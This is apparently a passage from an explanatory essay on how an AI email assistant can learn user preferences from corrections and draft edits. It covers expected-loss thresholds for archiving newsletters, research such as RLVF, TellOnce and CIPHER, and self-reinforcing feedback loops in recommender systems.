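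The assistant should restore the other paid newsletters without waiting for the second correction. There is a 35 percent chance that the user wants them, and archiving is justified only below 3.2 percent. If missing an issue of a free newsletter of market commentary is a loss of only 5 units, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17 percent, so a 10 percent chance that the user wants it isn't enough to justify restoring it.

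The assistant should be more cautious with the reverse correction. If the user archives one issue of a paid newsletter by hand, the assistant should start archiving all paid newsletters only if it is at least 96.8 percent sure the user wants this. It should therefore usually generalize more broadly from corrections that restore mail than from corrections that remove it.

Asking is often worthwhile here under the value-of-information rule. If there is a 65 percent chance that the user doesn't want the other 36 paid issues, the expected loss from keeping them is about 23 units a month, compared with 2 for asking. The user is also already thinking about the newsletter. Asking "Keep just this one, or everything you pay for?" would resolve most of the uncertainty.

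### Corrections that models apply too widely or not at all

Language models can apply a correction too widely even when the user states its scope. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Simply adding such feedback to a model's instructions also changed its answers to unrelated requests. Their method generates example requests that the feedback covers, similar ones it doesn't cover, and unrelated ones. It then trains the model to change its answers only to the first group, which reduced overgeneralisation by 30 percent.

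Similar requests that the feedback doesn't cover are particularly useful for finding where a correction stops applying. For the economics weekly, an assistant could compare a paid economics newsletter, a free one and an advertisement from the same publisher. If it can't decide what the correction implies for one of them, it can ask the user about that one.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents follow corrections that users have already given. Agents with Mem0, the note-based memory system mentioned earlier, still broke 57.5 percent of the preferences that applied. Putting all the rules into the instructions reduced this to 45 percent. Violations fell to 29.9 percent when each rule specified when it applied and a separate check tested whether the agent had followed it. The test covered only 29 preferences, but it used six models.

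Their system, TellOnce, turns a correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions. If the scope remains unclear, the rule stays inactive. That is sensible for a coding convention, where a misapplied rule could spoil work in other projects. For the economics weekly, an inactive rule would leave the other 36 issues in the archive, which is the more harmful mistake. TellOnce also bases its rules on the user's words, and a user who moves a message back may not write anything.

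Sometimes the assistant shouldn't learn a lasting preference from a correction. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) argues that a system has to decide whether each new observation should revise its picture of the user, leave it unchanged, or stay separate from it. If the user wanted only one article about their employer, the correction should stay separate.

### Learning from edits to drafts

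A user can correct an assistant's email draft by editing it before sending. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, a method that learns from these edits. After a substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "informal, no closing". The system stores the description with a representation of the task. For a new draft, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar tasks and combines them.

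Over 200 rounds with a simulated user, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. The simulated user wanted different styles for different kinds of document. Two simpler methods applied corrections too widely by inferring one style for everything, and they led to more editing of summaries than no learning.

CIPHER treats a draft with little or no editing as a success and keeps the preference it used. This worked in the experiment because the simulated user checked every draft. A real user in a hurry may send a draft they dislike or haven't read closely. CIPHER would then store its own guess as a preference the user had confirmed.

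Not every edit reflects a lasting preference. Moving one meeting from Tuesday to Thursday doesn't show that the user prefers Thursdays in general. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps people coordinate with others by email, learns from a change of "Best regards" to "Thanks" but ignores changes to content such as dates.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) extended this work by training the model itself. They compared training it to imitate the edited text with training it only to prefer the edited text to the original. They also simulated a thorough editor, who fixes everything they dislike, and a partial editor, who fixes only some of it each time. The table shows how much editing the trained models' summaries needed, relative to the length of the draft.

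| Training method | Trained on thorough edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Combine both in training | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Switch between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 |

Imitation barely helped with partial edits, because the model also copied the faults that the editor had left in. Learning only that the edit was an improvement avoids treating the rest of the text as approved, but it made the summaries worse when the edits were thorough. For emails, this method did at least about as well as the others with both kinds of editor. Switching between models based on how much editing each one's drafts needed had the smallest worst-case shortfall, but combined training's was only trivially larger. These users were simulated too, so the results don't show how many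 real people edit like the partial editor.

### Guesses that seem to confirm themselves

An assistant also affects the behaviour it learns from. Researchers have studied this mostly in recommender systems, which choose products, videos or news for people. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes a loop in which the system collects data about users, learns a model from the data, and shows users results that influence what they do next. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) explains that people are more likely to rate items the system has recommended, so the ratings reflect its earlier choices as well as people's preferences.

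Suppose a user subscribes to two weeklies and usually opens half the issues of each. One month they open three of four issues of the first and one of four issues of the second. Chance alone produces a gap of two or more issues in about 29 percent of months. The assistant concludes that the user prefers the first weekly, so it archives new issues of the second. By the end of the year, the user has opened about 25 issues of the first and still only one of the second, and the assistant's guess looks well supported.

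The assistant can easily avoid part of this error. It should count only issues that the user had a chance to open, so that the comparison stays at three out of four against one out of four, however long the second weekly is in the archive. It should also give extra weight to choices it didn't influence, such as a search for the second weekly or a visit to its website. The simulation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) includes choices that users make independently of the recommendations.

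Better counting doesn't help if the user has changed. After a year without the second weekly, they may lose the habit of reading it and decide not to renew. That choice is their own, but it doesn't show that the original guess was right. Some users may push back instead. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) notes that earlier models assumed people always consume what the system recommends, and it models users who respond actively. To push back against an inbox assistant, the user would have to know what it was hiding.

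Personalisation doesn't necessarily break the loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which studies how language models and human preferences influence each other, argues that it can replace one shared echo chamber with a small one for each user. The harm may also be uneven. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) reports that users who benefited less from recommendations also became more like other users in their behaviour.

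The assistant can test its guess by leaving one issue of the second weekly in the inbox each month. Over six months, this adds at most 6 units of loss. If the user would still open half the issues they see, the chance that they would ignore all six is 1 in 64. Six ignored issues would be good evidence that the user no longer reads the weekly, but they wouldn't show whether the user had lost interest before the assistant started hiding it.
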